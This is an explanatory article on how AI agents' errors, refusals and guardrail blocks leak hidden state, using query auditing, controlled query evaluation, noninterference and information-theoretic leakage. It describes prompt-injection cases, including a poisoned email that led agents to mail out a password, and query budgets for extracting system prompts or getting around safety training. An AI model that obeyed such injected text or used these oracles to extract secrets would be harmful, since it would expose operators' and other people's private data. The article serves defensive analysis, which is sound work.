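# Error messages and refusals as information leaks in AI agent systems

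## What an agent's errors and refusals can reveal

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as databases, email or code, together with the software that runs it. An agent usually holds information that its user has no right to know, including the operator's instructions, passwords for the tools, other people's records and the rules of a filter. This information is called hidden state. An attacker can try to make the agent reveal hidden state directly, or try to infer it by comparing the system's errors, refusals and sanitized outputs (answers from which a filter has removed or masked protected content). Security engineers call the second method a side channel because the information escapes through the system's behavior.

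Suppose a company runs an assistant that looks up staff records, and an employee asks it for a colleague's sick-leave record. When the assistant does not produce the record, it gives one of three replies: "no such record", "you are not permitted" or "the service failed". If the database looks for the record before checking permission, "you are not permitted" comes back only when a record exists, so the employee learns that the colleague has been on sick leave. This is an existence leak, a response that reveals that a record, file or rule exists without showing its content. Checking permission first removes the leak, at least from the wording of the reply.

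### One request, step by step

The agent's software puts a system prompt in front of the employee's message. This prompt holds the operator's standing instructions and in this case might list the departments whose records are off limits. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) describes how both texts enter the model through the same channel, separated only by special tokens. Training teaches the model to give the system prompt priority, but no hard boundary enforces it. The model's input therefore contains some hidden state before anything has gone wrong, though at this stage only the operator can see it.

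The model then either writes a reply or produces a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and parameters. If the model itself declines, in whatever words, that is a refusal, and the employee reads it directly. If it produces a tool call, the surrounding software intercepts the text, runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

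The tool's side holds the records and usually the credential that opens the database. The assistant's three replies also start there, as errors that go to the model first. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools, calling them and returning results. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this step, divides failures into two groups. Protocol errors cover unknown tools, malformed requests and server errors, and the agent's software may pass them to the model. Tool execution errors cover failed outside services, invalid input and breaches of business rules, and the software should pass them to the model so that it can correct itself. A permission error from the staff database would most naturally fall into the second group, so by default the model would see it.

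Many operators add a guardrail, a separate component that checks inputs, tool calls or outputs and can block them. Unlike a refusal, a block stops the request regardless of what the model would have done with it. The guardrail's rules add to the system's hidden state, and knowing them would help an attacker get around them. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which the message that follows a block goes into the running record of the session, where the agent, the user and any attacker watching the session can all read it.

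The employee may see more than the final answer. Some interfaces also show the documents behind an answer, the parameters of each tool call or the raw text that a tool returned. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these as places where private data can surface. It distinguishes internal exposure, in which the system selects private data and uses it in its computation, from external leakage, in which an attacker can recover some of that data from something visible. If the assistant loads the sick-leave record into the model's input and then replies "you are not permitted", the whole record has been exposed internally, but perhaps only one fact about it has leaked externally.

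Finally, the log, which ordinarily only the operator's staff can read, has to be fairly detailed to be useful. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a case close to the running example: a junior developer asks a project agent about financial risks, and the agent returns text from a restricted file on salaries because the retrieval software never checked the developer's permissions. The paper's proposed remedy includes a log that links each user to the query and the document, so that the operator can spot such accesses. Such a log contains the true cause of every failure and also shows which users sought information about which people.

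### Direct and inferential leaks

In a direct leak, the message contains the secret. For example, if the staff database is down, the library that opens the connection may raise an error that includes the full connection address and its password. A carelessly written tool server returns that text, perhaps inside a stack trace (the list of program calls under way at the moment of failure), and the model repeats it to the employee. PolicyLayer's *Credential leak via error messages*, a page from a vendor of agent security software, traces such a secret from the tool into the model's input, and then into replies, transcripts and monitoring systems. As of April 2026, the vendor had found no named public incident that followed this exact path, although error messages in ordinary software have exposed passwords.

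In an inferential leak, the message is harmless by itself but reveals information because a different message would have appeared in other circumstances. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) gives the example of hostile text that leads an agent to request a protected system file. A policy engine correctly denies the request. If the denial reads "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent can infer that the file exists and later pass that inference to the attacker in an email. Defences that label sensitive data and track the labels miss this leak because no data from the file has moved. The constructed scenario does not show how often agents behave this way in practice, but the logic holds for any system whose denials have distinguishable causes. Chinaei adds that a single denial may reveal little while a series of them shows what a system protects, so it helps to measure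 in bits how much each reply discloses.

Some well-known measurements cover only direct leaks. Evertz and colleagues planted a secret string in an agent's environment and counted a leak only when that string appeared in a message the attacker could observe. They chose this definition to avoid arguments about what counts as sensitive, and they call it a conservative lower bound. It still captures serious failures, such as a demonstration in which a malicious email got agents built on two Llama models to mail out a password from a cloud document in 99% of attempts. But the test would not count any leaks from an assistant that confirmed the existence of every sick-leave record in the company without printing one.

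Ordinary software has had names for both problems for years. The nonprofit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of flaws in software and hardware, and three of its classes apply here:

- MITRE's *CWE-209* is the direct leak, an error message that includes sensitive information about the program's environment, its users or their data.
- MITRE's *CWE-203* is any difference in behaviour that an unauthorized party can observe and that exposes security-relevant information about the system's state.
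- MITRE's *CWE-204* is the narrower case of CWE-203 in which the difference lies in the responses themselves.

The catalogue's standard example is a login page that shows one message for an unknown username and another for a wrong password. An attacker can try names until the second message appears, and then has a valid username, which is half of what is needed to log in. The page is an oracle, a system whose visible reaction reliably reveals hidden information. MITRE notes that such a difference can be a bug or a deliberate design choice. A deliberate difference is probably harder to remove, since somebody wanted the more helpful message.

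### Differences an attacker can observe

The simplest difference an outsider can observe is whether the agent refuses at all. In at least one test, assistants that withheld a secret rarely did so by refusing. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, includes questions from people who should not receive the owner's private facts. Of 4,202 responses that did not reveal the secret, 0.7% were refusals, 71.5% amounted to "don't know", 7.8% stated a wrong fact, and the rest fit none of these categories. Models that had the fact refused twice in 1,095 trials and disclosed it in 75 to 99% of them, so the "don't know" replies mostly came from assistants that had failed to find the fact, not from ones that chose to withhold it. An outsider cannot easily tell such a reply from a true "no such record", whereas a refusal from the same assistant would stand out.

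Guardrails also vary widely in how much explanation they give. Man and colleagues distinguish silent guardrails, which return nothing or a fixed sentence, from explanatory ones, which write a message specific to the rejection. Both kinds reveal that something was blocked, but an explanatory guardrail may also reveal which value, source or route triggered the block. Commercial services fall somewhere between the two. According to Microsoft's documentation of its default safety policies for Azure OpenAI, a blocked request returns an error that includes the category of content that triggered the filter.

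Responses with the same wording can carry different status codes, which are short machine-readable labels. Microsoft's content filter returns an HTTP 400 error when it catches the user's prompt. When it catches the model's answer instead, the response normally comes back empty, with a field that gives the content filter as the reason it ended. A program can therefore tell whether the prompt or the answer triggered the filter. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a similar field for its Claude models, with the value "refusal" and an accompanying category and explanation. Despite that label, this is a block, because it comes from a separate classifier. These fields go to the software that called the model, and end users see them only if the developer passes them along.

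Response time can leak information even when the response itself doesn't change. MITRE's examples under CWE-203 include a file server that took a different amount of time to respond when a username existed, and a product that used a shorter timeout for users who did not exist. The staff database might also answer quickly when there is no record and more slowly when it has to fetch one and then check permissions. In an agent, the time the model takes to write its reply would make this difference harder to detect, but how much harder would have to be measured.

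An agent's next action can also reveal why a request failed, a leak with no close equivalent on a login page. The agent may retry after "the service failed", ask for another spelling of the name after "no such record", or offer to contact the personnel department after "you are not permitted". Even if an operator gave all three failures the same final message, the agent's behaviour could still reveal the cause.

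### The user and the outsider

The literature assumes two kinds of adversary, and results for one do not automatically apply to the other. The first is the user. A nosy employee, for example, can read each reply and change the next question accordingly, which makes the employee an adaptive attacker. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker of this general type, who uses only inputs open to any user and sees no internal logs. Man and colleagues use the term "rogue-user" model for the case in which the requester is the attacker.

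The second adversary is an outsider who puts text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a shared document or a web page. In the staff example, this could be a job applicant whose CV contains hidden instructions. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. Evertz and colleagues let their attacker alter only the data inside a single tool. Chinaei also assumes an outsider and excludes malicious users.

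An outsider, unlike the employee, needs a way to get the information back. The assistant's reply goes to the employee, so the applicant learns nothing from "you are not permitted" unless the agent later does something the applicant can see. This is why the later email matters so much in Chinaei's scenario. Man and colleagues give their outsider more power. In their "verified-user" model, the attacker sits between an honest user and the agent, can rewrite both the user's messages and the tools' results, and reads every public message from the guardrail. This is a sensible assumption for a stress test, but most people who send a poisoned email could do much less.

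### Why an agent is harder to quiet than a web server

MITRE advises that an error message in ordinary software should contain only the minimal details useful to its intended audience, and that anything more should go into a log. On a website, that audience is a person who can call the help desk, but an agent's tool errors go to a model that has to decide what to do next using only the text it receives.

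The designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changed it so that models can see why a tool rejected their input. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, the proposal they adopted, describes a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. When the tool returned the rejection as a protocol error, the model never saw the reason, and the coding assistant Cursor would typically send a date in 2024 and then repeat the request three times. The current specification applies the same reasoning to handles, the identifiers an agent uses to return to something it created earlier, such as a shopping basket. A call with an expired or unknown handle should produce an error that identifies the problem, because the model can then create a new one. If outsiders can guess handles, such errors leak which ones exist, so the same guidance recommends opaque handles and a permission check on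 every call.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* likewise advises developers to return specific, actionable errors instead of opaque codes or tracebacks. Removing tracebacks helps both usefulness and security, because they confuse models and expose the system's internals. Specific errors are more useful to the agent, but they can also reveal more to an attacker.

Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, safely provoked 21 failures on ten live MCP servers and examined what a program could learn from each result. The structured fields, which ordinary code can read without interpreting sentences, marked 18 of the 21 as failures but never identified the specific cause. The accompanying text identified the cause in 19 cases, and in three it was the only sign of failure. The sample is small and was coded by one person. It consists mainly of nonexistent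 tools and arguments of the wrong type, with a single authentication failure, so it does not show how much permission errors leak. The results do suggest that an operator who strips out the text will often remove the model's only account of what went wrong.

Careful wording in a tool's error message may not prevent a leak, because the model can paraphrase the message before it reaches the user. The staff database might return "request could not be completed", and the model, which also has the employee's question and the system prompt in its context, might turn this into "I can't open that record", which implies that the record exists. That implication may be false, since the model could be guessing.

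Randomness makes an agent's replies harder to interpret. The login page in MITRE's example returns the same message every time, so one reply is conclusive. Anthropic points out that agents, however, can respond differently from identical starting conditions. An employee who gets "you are not permitted" once cannot be sure that the reply reflects the database rather than chance. Asking repeatedly and comparing how often each reply appears would make the employee somewhat more certain. Researchers testing for such leaks have the same problem. One differing pair of replies proves very little, so they have to repeat each question enough times to separate the secret's influence from the model's ordinary variation.

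## Why a refusal that depends on a secret reveals it

Database researchers met this problem decades before language models, because hospitals and statistical agencies wanted to answer questions about groups without disclosing anything about any one person. One of their tools was the query auditor, a program that either answers a question truthfully or denies it. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* separates offline auditing, which checks a finished list of questions and answers for breaches, from online auditing, which decides on each question as it arrives. The obvious online rule is to deny a question only when its true answer, combined with the earlier answers, would expose someone's private value. *Simulatable Auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed that this rule fails because the denials themselves reveal information.

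### Three salaries

Suppose a database holds three people's salaries, and the asker is allowed to learn facts about the group but not any individual's salary. The asker requests the highest of the three salaries and learns it is 9. The asker then requests the highest of the first two.

If one of the first two people earns 9, the answer is 9 again. This answer is harmless because the asker cannot tell which of them earns 9, and the third person could earn any amount up to 9. If both earn less, the answer would be a lower number, such as 7, and it would reveal that the third person earns 9. An auditor that follows the obvious rule answers in the first case and denies in the second. An asker who knows the rule can therefore infer from the denial that the third person earns 9, the salary the auditor was meant to protect, even without seeing the 7.

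A single denial can reveal everyone's salary. Suppose the asker learns that the three salaries add up to 15, then asks for the highest and is denied. The highest cannot be below 5, or the sum would be less than 15. If it were above 5, the salaries would differ and the asker could not tell who earned which, so the auditor would have answered. So the highest is 5, and all three people must earn 5.

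Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that earlier work had overlooked this leak. As a result, an attacker could use some auditors that other researchers had proposed to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

Published tables have the same weakness, even though nobody asks them questions. Statistical agencies often hide the small cells of a table, then hide some others so that readers cannot recover the small ones by subtraction. Nabar and Mishra (2010), in *Releasing Private Contingency Tables*, built an example that counts carriers of a certain gene by hair and eye colour. The agency in it hides every cell of 5 or less, and then as few others as it can:

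| | Blonde | Brown | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue eyes | hidden | hidden | hidden | 110 |
| Other eyes | hidden | hidden | hidden | 105 |
| Total | 55 | 105 | 55 | 215 |

By the standards of the time, this table looked safe. The totals alone allow anything from 0 to 55 in each blonde or black cell and from 0 to 105 in each brown one. But a reader who knows the hiding rule can infer more. If only one or two cells were small, the agency would have hidden at most four, so at least three must be small. No column can contain two small cells, because its total would then be 10 or less. Each column therefore has exactly one, and the row totals leave only two possible arrangements.

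In one arrangement, the small cells are brown hair with blue eyes, blonde hair with other eyes, and black hair with other eyes. A reader with general knowledge about the gene might conclude that this arrangement is the more likely one. At most 5 of the 105 brown-haired carriers would then have blue eyes, so at least 100 would not. If population figures show exactly 100 brown-haired people without blue eyes, all of them carry the gene.

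Nabar and Mishra argue that an agency should not rely on keeping its hiding rule secret. They follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a cryptographic system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. The rest of the theory nearly always makes the same assumption, that the asker knows the rule and lacks only the data.

### Deciding without looking

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim fixed this by stopping the auditor from looking at the answer before deciding whether to give it. A simulatable auditor decides using only the past questions and answers, the new question, and general facts about how the data are distributed, provided the asker could know those facts too. It is called simulatable because the asker could run the same decision procedure and predict every denial.

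A denial reveals nothing new if the asker could have predicted it. After the first salary question, the asker can list all the combinations of salaries whose maximum is 9. The obvious auditor's denial rules out every combination in which one of the first two people earns 9, so the third salary must be 9. A simulatable auditor has no more information than the asker, so it must treat all the combinations alike, and its denial rules out none of them.

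Simulatability only prevents the denials from leaking information. An auditor that answered every question would also be predictable, but it would expose everyone's data. The auditor must therefore also deny a question whenever at least one database consistent with the past answers would make the true answer revealing. In the salary example, some combinations on the list have a third salary of 9 and lower ones before it, so the auditor denies the second question whatever the actual salaries are.

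The simulatable auditor's drawback is that it also withholds harmless answers. If the three salaries are independent draws from the same distribution and no two are equal, each person is equally likely to be the top earner. Two times in three, then, one of the first two people earns the 9 and the answer would have been harmless. The auditor must still deny the query, because if it answered in the harmless cases, the asker could infer from a denial that the case was harmful.

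*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* uses the same fix in programs that track what an asker probably believes. It considers a rule that rejects a question if the answer would let the asker assign more than a 15% probability to a person's true age. If the answer would push only one age above that limit, the program rejects the question only when that is the person's real age, so the rejection reveals the age. The fix is to test the limit against every possible age and reject the question if any of them would exceed it.

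How needless the denials are depends partly on how strict a definition of privacy the auditor enforces. Nabar and Mishra use a graded one. For each person and each value v that the person's private attribute might take, they compare the attacker's probability for v before and after seeing the table, and require that

|1 − P(v after) / P(v before)| ≤ ε

With ε at 0.1, an attacker who gave somebody a 20% chance of carrying the gene could end up with an estimate between 18% and 22%. The program estimates how likely a cell is to contain a number that would shift beliefs too far, and hides the cell if the risk is too high. It bases that estimate on the general distribution of the data, without reading the number itself.

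The definition works only if the attacker's starting beliefs are roughly right. Nabar and Mishra imagine a population in which half the people have some trait, and an attacker who thinks that only 1% do. Publishing the overall total would change the attacker's opinion of everyone, though it reveals nothing specific to any one person. A program that had to protect against every mistaken belief could publish nothing, so they assume that the attacker already knows the general distribution. This seems fair for hair colour, but it is harder to say what the general distribution would be for the contents of a company's shared drive.

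*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes that an auditor work out everything each denial discloses, then use this along with the past answers to judge each later question. The method handles mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and deviations, but it requires solving a series of optimization problems.

### Refusing and lying

Auditing mostly concerns numbers. Controlled query evaluation states the problem in terms of logic and also considers giving false answers, which auditors do not do. George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet studied refusals in this setting in 1983. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) later brought refusal, lying and a combination of the two into one framework.

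The program that controls the answers, usually called a censor, has a policy and a log. The policy lists the sentences the asker must never be able to infer. The log contains what the asker is presumed to know already and every answer so far. Before each reply, the censor checks whether the log and the reply together would imply a sentence in the policy.

Suppose the list contains "this colleague is on sick leave", and an employee asks whether it is true. The policy allows the employee to learn that the colleague is not on sick leave. But if the censor answered "no" when the sentence was false and refused only when it was true, a refusal would mean "yes". The censor therefore has to refuse in both cases, withholding a harmless "no" to protect the "yes". More generally, it has to refuse whenever *either* possible answer would imply a listed sentence. Because this test doesn't depend on the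 true answer, the refusing censor is a simulatable auditor described in different notation.

Real databases have gaps, so the truthful answer to a yes-or-no query may be that the value is undefined. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) studies censors for such databases. In its medical example, it must always appear possible to the user that a given person does not have AIDS. The paper assumes that the user knows both the policy and the censor's algorithm, so if the censor refuses only when the database contains a "yes", a refusal reveals that answer. If the censor also refuses when the value is undefined, the user can no longer tell the two cases apart. This requires fewer extra refusals than the two-answer case, but a refusal still shows that the database does not contain a "no".

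A lying censor returns the opposite of the true answer when the truth would reveal a secret. When asked about the sick leave, it answers "no" whether or not that is true. The employee who knows the algorithm cannot tell a true "no" from a false one and so learns nothing. The censor never has to refuse, so every question gets a definite answer, and many of the answers are true.

A censor that lies has to keep its lies consistent. Suppose the policy also lists "this colleague is suspended", and the employee first asks whether the colleague is either on sick leave or suspended. A truthful "yes" reveals neither secret by itself. But when the employee then asks about each possibility in turn, the censor must say "no" to both, and the three answers contradict each other. To avoid this, the censor has to lie in answer to the first question, treating the statement that *at least one* of the listed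 sentences is true as another secret. As the list grows, this rule forces the censor to give false answers to a larger number of ordinary questions.

Lying also fails completely if the policy forbids the employee to conclude either answer, since every definite reply asserts one of them and only refusal remains. Lying can do harm that isn't part of the logic, too. A manager who is arranging cover for absent staff, and so has good reason to ask, may act on a false "no".

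A censor that can both lie and refuse avoids part of the trouble. It tells the truth when that is safe, lies when only the truth would give something away, and refuses when either answer would. Whether it refuses doesn't depend on which answer is true, so a refusal still adds nothing to what the employee knows. The censor also no longer has to protect the combined statement, because it can refuse when its earlier answers have left it no safe lie. Researchers are still working to reduce the burden on honest askers. Bonatti, Cima and colleagues (2025) do this in *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* for ontologies, which are databases with formal rules for deriving new facts from stored ones.

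### Programs that stop

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer stated a more general condition called noninterference. In their version, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands changes what the second group can see. A single program meets the condition if any two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets look the same to an outsider. An outsider can see a denial, so simulatable auditing is roughly noninterference applied to the decision to deny.

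Programming tools that check for noninterference usually enforce a weaker version, which allows a secret to affect whether the program finishes or hangs. They do this because it is difficult to prove that a program always finishes, and banning every loop that depends on a secret would rule out too many useful programs. The traditional excuse was that a program either finishes or doesn't, so each run leaks at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

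Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008) that a program that hangs depending on a secret can be assumed to leak at most one bit only if it produces all its output at the end. Their counterexample prints the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and hangs when it reaches the secret number, so the last number on the screen is the secret. Checking tools such as Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner accept programs of this kind because the printing does not depend on the secret, and the one step that does depend on it prints nothing.

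A program can leak the secret by crashing as well as by hanging. Askarov and colleagues also wrote a version that crashes by running out of memory for nested calls, and they note that any uncaught error would work. An outsider can learn as much from the point at which a program fails as from anything it prints.

The attacker's knowledge can be described as the set of all secrets consistent with the outputs so far. Under full noninterference, that set never shrinks. Under the weaker version, it may shrink because an output appeared, but not because of which output it was. So at each step the attacker can learn only whether the program continued or stopped. After up to t outputs, the attacker can distinguish at most t + 1 endings, while a secret of N bits has 2^N possible values. If all the values are equally likely, the chance of guessing the secret correctly is at most (t + 1)/2^N.

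The counterexample is therefore about as bad as this kind of leak can get in a single run. It amounts to trying every possible secret in turn, which is infeasible for long secrets. Askarov and colleagues measured a 32-bit number leaking in under six seconds on a 3 GHz processor. From that rate, they estimated that a credit card number with 15 significant digits would take about 18 and a half days to leak, and they considered a 128-bit encryption key out of reach.

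Most secrets in a staff database are much shorter than a key. Whether somebody is on sick leave, for example, is one bit. With N = 1 and a single observation, the bound on the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is 2/2, or certainty, so the bound gives no protection. A password in the same agent's configuration might be quite safe from this kind of leak even though every yes-or-no fact about the staff is exposed to it.

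How strictly to treat such leaks depends on who wrote the program. In *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, Bay and Askarov observe that potentially harmful code calls for the strict condition, while the relaxed one is practical for code that nobody expects to exploit its own failures. Systems that mix the two kinds of code had no suitable intermediate condition, so they set out to provide one. An agent is an awkward example of such a mixture because its software may be trustworthy, but it acts on requests and documents that an attacker may have written.

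### When a language model decides

Suppose the staff assistant loads a colleague's file into the model's input, and the model decides from the contents whether to answer, as the obvious auditor did. If the model refuses to discuss the colleague's attendance when the file mentions an illness and answers otherwise, its refusals reveal who has been ill. Telling the model to be more careful could make the leak worse. A model that always refused about sick colleagues and never about healthy ones would not state that anyone was ill, but a user could identify every sick colleague from its refusals.

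In *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering*, Rollings, O’Sullivan and Kulshrestha (2023) tried to teach a question-answering system to keep one particular fact secret from an adversarial questioner, as a proof of concept. Such a system can fail by revealing the secret or by refusing unrelated questions. The older theory suggests keeping some of the needless refusals, rather than eliminating them all, provided they make a refusal about the secret look like any other.

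The straightforward way to apply the theory is to have ordinary code check permission before anything opens the file. Checking in the same order stops the staff database from revealing whether a record exists. Some harmless requests will fail, as they do under a simulatable auditor.

A model that has already read the file might, in principle, still refuse equally often whatever the file contains, but this is hard to show. Every proof above relies on an exact rule. The auditor's denials are safe because anyone can compute them in advance, and Askarov and colleagues' bounds are for deterministic programs, which always do the same thing with the same inputs. A language model's refusals vary with chance and with the wording of the request, and its operator cannot write down the rule that produces them. The best the operator can do is estimate refusal rates over many trials and compare them, which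 doesn't guarantee that the rates are equal.

Even a single reply from such a model can be informative. Suppose it refuses 90% of the time when a record exists and 10% of the time when it does not. If the employee initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the record exists, one refusal raises that estimate to 90%.

The theory also assumes that the censor has a finite list of secret sentences and can test whether a reply would imply any of them. Most agents have no such list, because their hidden state changes with whatever documents the retrieval software fetches. There is no exact test of what a sentence of ordinary English, such as "I can't open that record", implies. A model can give false answers without any policy behind them, and nothing keeps those answers consistent in the way that a lying censor's must be. An AI system that gave misleading replies deliberately would have to keep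 them consistent, as the censor does.

Biskup and Weibert's method for censors still works when the user has read the policy, so they can treat the policy as public. Many operators keep their filter rules confidential, and for them the argument for simulatable denials only partly holds. A predictable denial reveals nothing about the data, but every denial reveals something about the rule to an asker who doesn't yet know it. An operator can try to hide the rule as well as the records, but the theory offers a proof only for hiding the records behind a fixed rule.

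Finally, auditors and censors both need a complete history. In the salary example, the second question is dangerous only because of the first, so an auditor with no record of the first would allow the second. An assistant that starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones has this problem. So does one that keeps a separate history for each employee, if two employees compare their answers.

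## How much a response gives away, in bits

Removing every leak would mean withholding many harmless answers, so an operator needs to know how large each leak is. Information theory measures this in bits. It starts from entropy, the attacker's uncertainty about the hidden state before any reply arrives. A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fact that the attacker already knows has an entropy of 0. If T is the hidden property and p(t) is the probability that it has the value t, then

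H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Mutual information is the amount by which a reply reduces this uncertainty, averaged over all the replies the system might give. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, defines a leak in this way, as the initial uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty. If a program holds a random 32-bit number and prints its last five binary digits, it leaks 5 bits and 27 remain. For an observation Z and a hidden property T, the formula is

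I(Z;T) = Σ p(z,t) log₂ [ p(z,t) / (p(z) p(t)) ]

The fraction compares how often a reply and a value of the property occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. When the reply and the property are unrelated, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the reply leaks nothing, which is the special case called noninterference.

### A yes-or-no example

Suppose the staff assistant has a colleague's file in its input, and an employee asks a harmless-looking question about that colleague. T is whether the colleague is on sick leave, and Z is whether the assistant refuses or answers. The table shows the leak for some invented refusal rates.

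| Chance of sick leave beforehand | Refusals if on leave | Refusals if not | Chance of sick leave after a refusal | Average leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 0.24 bits |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 67% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.47 bits |

In the top row, the two replies are fully distinct, so one reply settles the question and leaks the whole bit.

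An assistant that refuses 40% of the time when the colleague is on sick leave, and never otherwise, leaks less. If the chance of sick leave is 50%, the employee gets a refusal 20% of the time, which removes all the uncertainty. The other 80% of the time, the employee gets an answer, which lowers the chance of sick leave to 37.5% and leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76 bits, so the leak is 0.24 bits.

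If the assistant also refuses 20% of the time when nobody is ill, the leak falls to about a seventh of that. A refusal now raises the chance of sick leave only to 67%, and an answer lowers it to 43%. However, one in five harmless questions goes unanswered. Randomness and over-refusal both reduce the leak, but it disappears only when the assistant refuses equally often whether or not someone is ill.

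In the bottom row, the employee initially thinks sick leave is unlikely. Distinct replies still reveal the truth completely, but they leak only 0.47 bits because that was all the uncertainty there was to remove. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2024) distinguishes global leakage, a single figure for the whole system, from pointwise leakage, which depends on the reply the attacker receives. By one of its pointwise measures, a refusal here leaks 3.3 bits because it makes sick leave ten times as probable, while an answer leaks only 0.15. The average is low because nine replies in ten confirm what the employee already expected.

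Ranking two systems by average leakage can even put them in the wrong order. The Aarhus University slides include an example of two programs, worked out here for a 64-bit secret. One prints the whole secret if the secret is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The other always prints the last nine binary digits. The second program leaks slightly more on average, 9 bits against about 8.2, but it always leaves 2^55 possibilities, whereas the first gives away the entire secret one time in eight.

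The slides therefore present another measure, min-entropy leakage, which tracks the attacker's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. By this measure, the first program leaks about 61 bits and the second still leaks 9. But it misses information that doesn't improve the attacker's single best guess. Suppose a colleague has a 10% chance of being on sick leave, and the assistant refuses 40% of the time if they are and 20% of the time if they aren't. A refusal raises the chance to 18%, so the employee's best guess is still that the colleague is not on sick leave, and the min-entropy leakage is zero. The refusal would still help an employee who only wanted to know which colleagues to watch more closely.

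### Asking more than once

A small leak can grow if the attacker can observe it repeatedly. Taylor and colleagues study an attacker who sees many replies that are independent given the secret. If each possible secret produces a different distribution of replies, the mutual information between the secret and the replies approaches the secret's full entropy exponentially fast as replies accumulate. The attacker cannot distinguish secrets that produce exactly the same distribution, however many replies it sees.

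Under the same assumption, suppose an employee puts ten questions to the assistant that refuses 40% of the time for sick colleagues and never for healthy ones. If the colleague is on leave, the employee will get at least one refusal 99% of the time. The employee needs more questions if the assistant refuses 40% of the time for sick colleagues and 20% for healthy ones. After 100 questions, an employee who concluded "on leave" from 30 or more refusals, and "not on leave" from fewer, would be right about 99% of the time.

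Extra replies help an observer on average, but a particular reply can leave the observer less certain. Taylor and colleagues describe a survey in which half the participants have a criminal record, and the publisher flips each answer with probability one in six to give people deniability. Someone who sees one published "no" can be five-sixths sure that the participant has no record. If a second, independently scrambled copy of the same answer is "yes", the odds return to even.

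Independence is a strong assumption for an agent. If an assistant always gives the same reply to the same question, the employee learns nothing more by repeating it. Even if the employee rewords the question, the model may refuse for the same irrelevant reason each time, and 100 refusals would then provide much less evidence than calculated.

### How many queries an attacker needs

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, used mutual information to estimate the cost of attacking a language model. If the attacker accepts a probability ε of failing, and each reply leaks I(Z;T) bits, their lower bound on the number of queries is

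log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

Halving the leak doubles the number of queries the attacker needs. Greater accuracy takes comparatively few extra queries, since cutting the error from 10% to 1% also only doubles the number.

The bound accounts for an adaptive attacker by using the leak from the most revealing query available. It requires the model's internal randomness to be fresh each time and unrelated to the secret or to earlier replies. To cover longer secrets, such as a whole system prompt, Kaneko and Baldwin also assume that the replies are independent and identically distributed once the secret is fixed. An agent that remembers the conversation would probably violate this assumption. They show that an attacker can come close to the bound by keeping a running score of the evidence and stopping once the score passes a threshold.

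The formula works better as a scaling law than as a strict minimum. With fully distinct replies and a 1% error, its estimate is about seven queries, although one is enough. For the 40% and 20% refusal rates, its estimate is about 180 queries for an accuracy that 100 independent replies achieve. An operator who capped users just below the formula's figure would get less protection than expected.

A simpler, safer calculation is to multiply the leak from one reply by the number of replies. Under the independence assumption, replies to the same kind of question cannot leak more than this in total. Twenty replies at the 40% and 20% rates therefore leak at most 0.7 bits. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university in Abu Dhabi, recommends this kind of budget, in which operators who show users more allow them fewer queries.

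Extracting a long secret takes far more queries than extracting a yes-or-no fact. For a secret with K equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin derive a separate minimum of ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z;T) queries, where ε is the error rate the attacker accepts and I(Z;T) is the number of bits each reply leaks. A random six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker who accepts a 1% error rate needs at least 19 replies that leak a full bit each, or about 540 that leak 0.035 bits each.

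Kaneko and Baldwin tested attacks on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They tried to extract system prompts, get around safety training, or recover text that they had made a model forget, and they varied what the attacker could see. An attacker who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Adding the probabilities the model assigned to its words cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's written reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

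The theory predicts that, on logarithmic scales, the number of queries falls along a line with a slope of −1 as the leak grows. For attacks that adapted to the replies, the average slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97. For attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, because these attacks did not use what the replies revealed. The paper describes all the adaptive slopes as statistically indistinguishable from −1. One test on DeepSeek-R1 narrowly crossed the usual threshold for a significant difference, which is not surprising given the number of tests.

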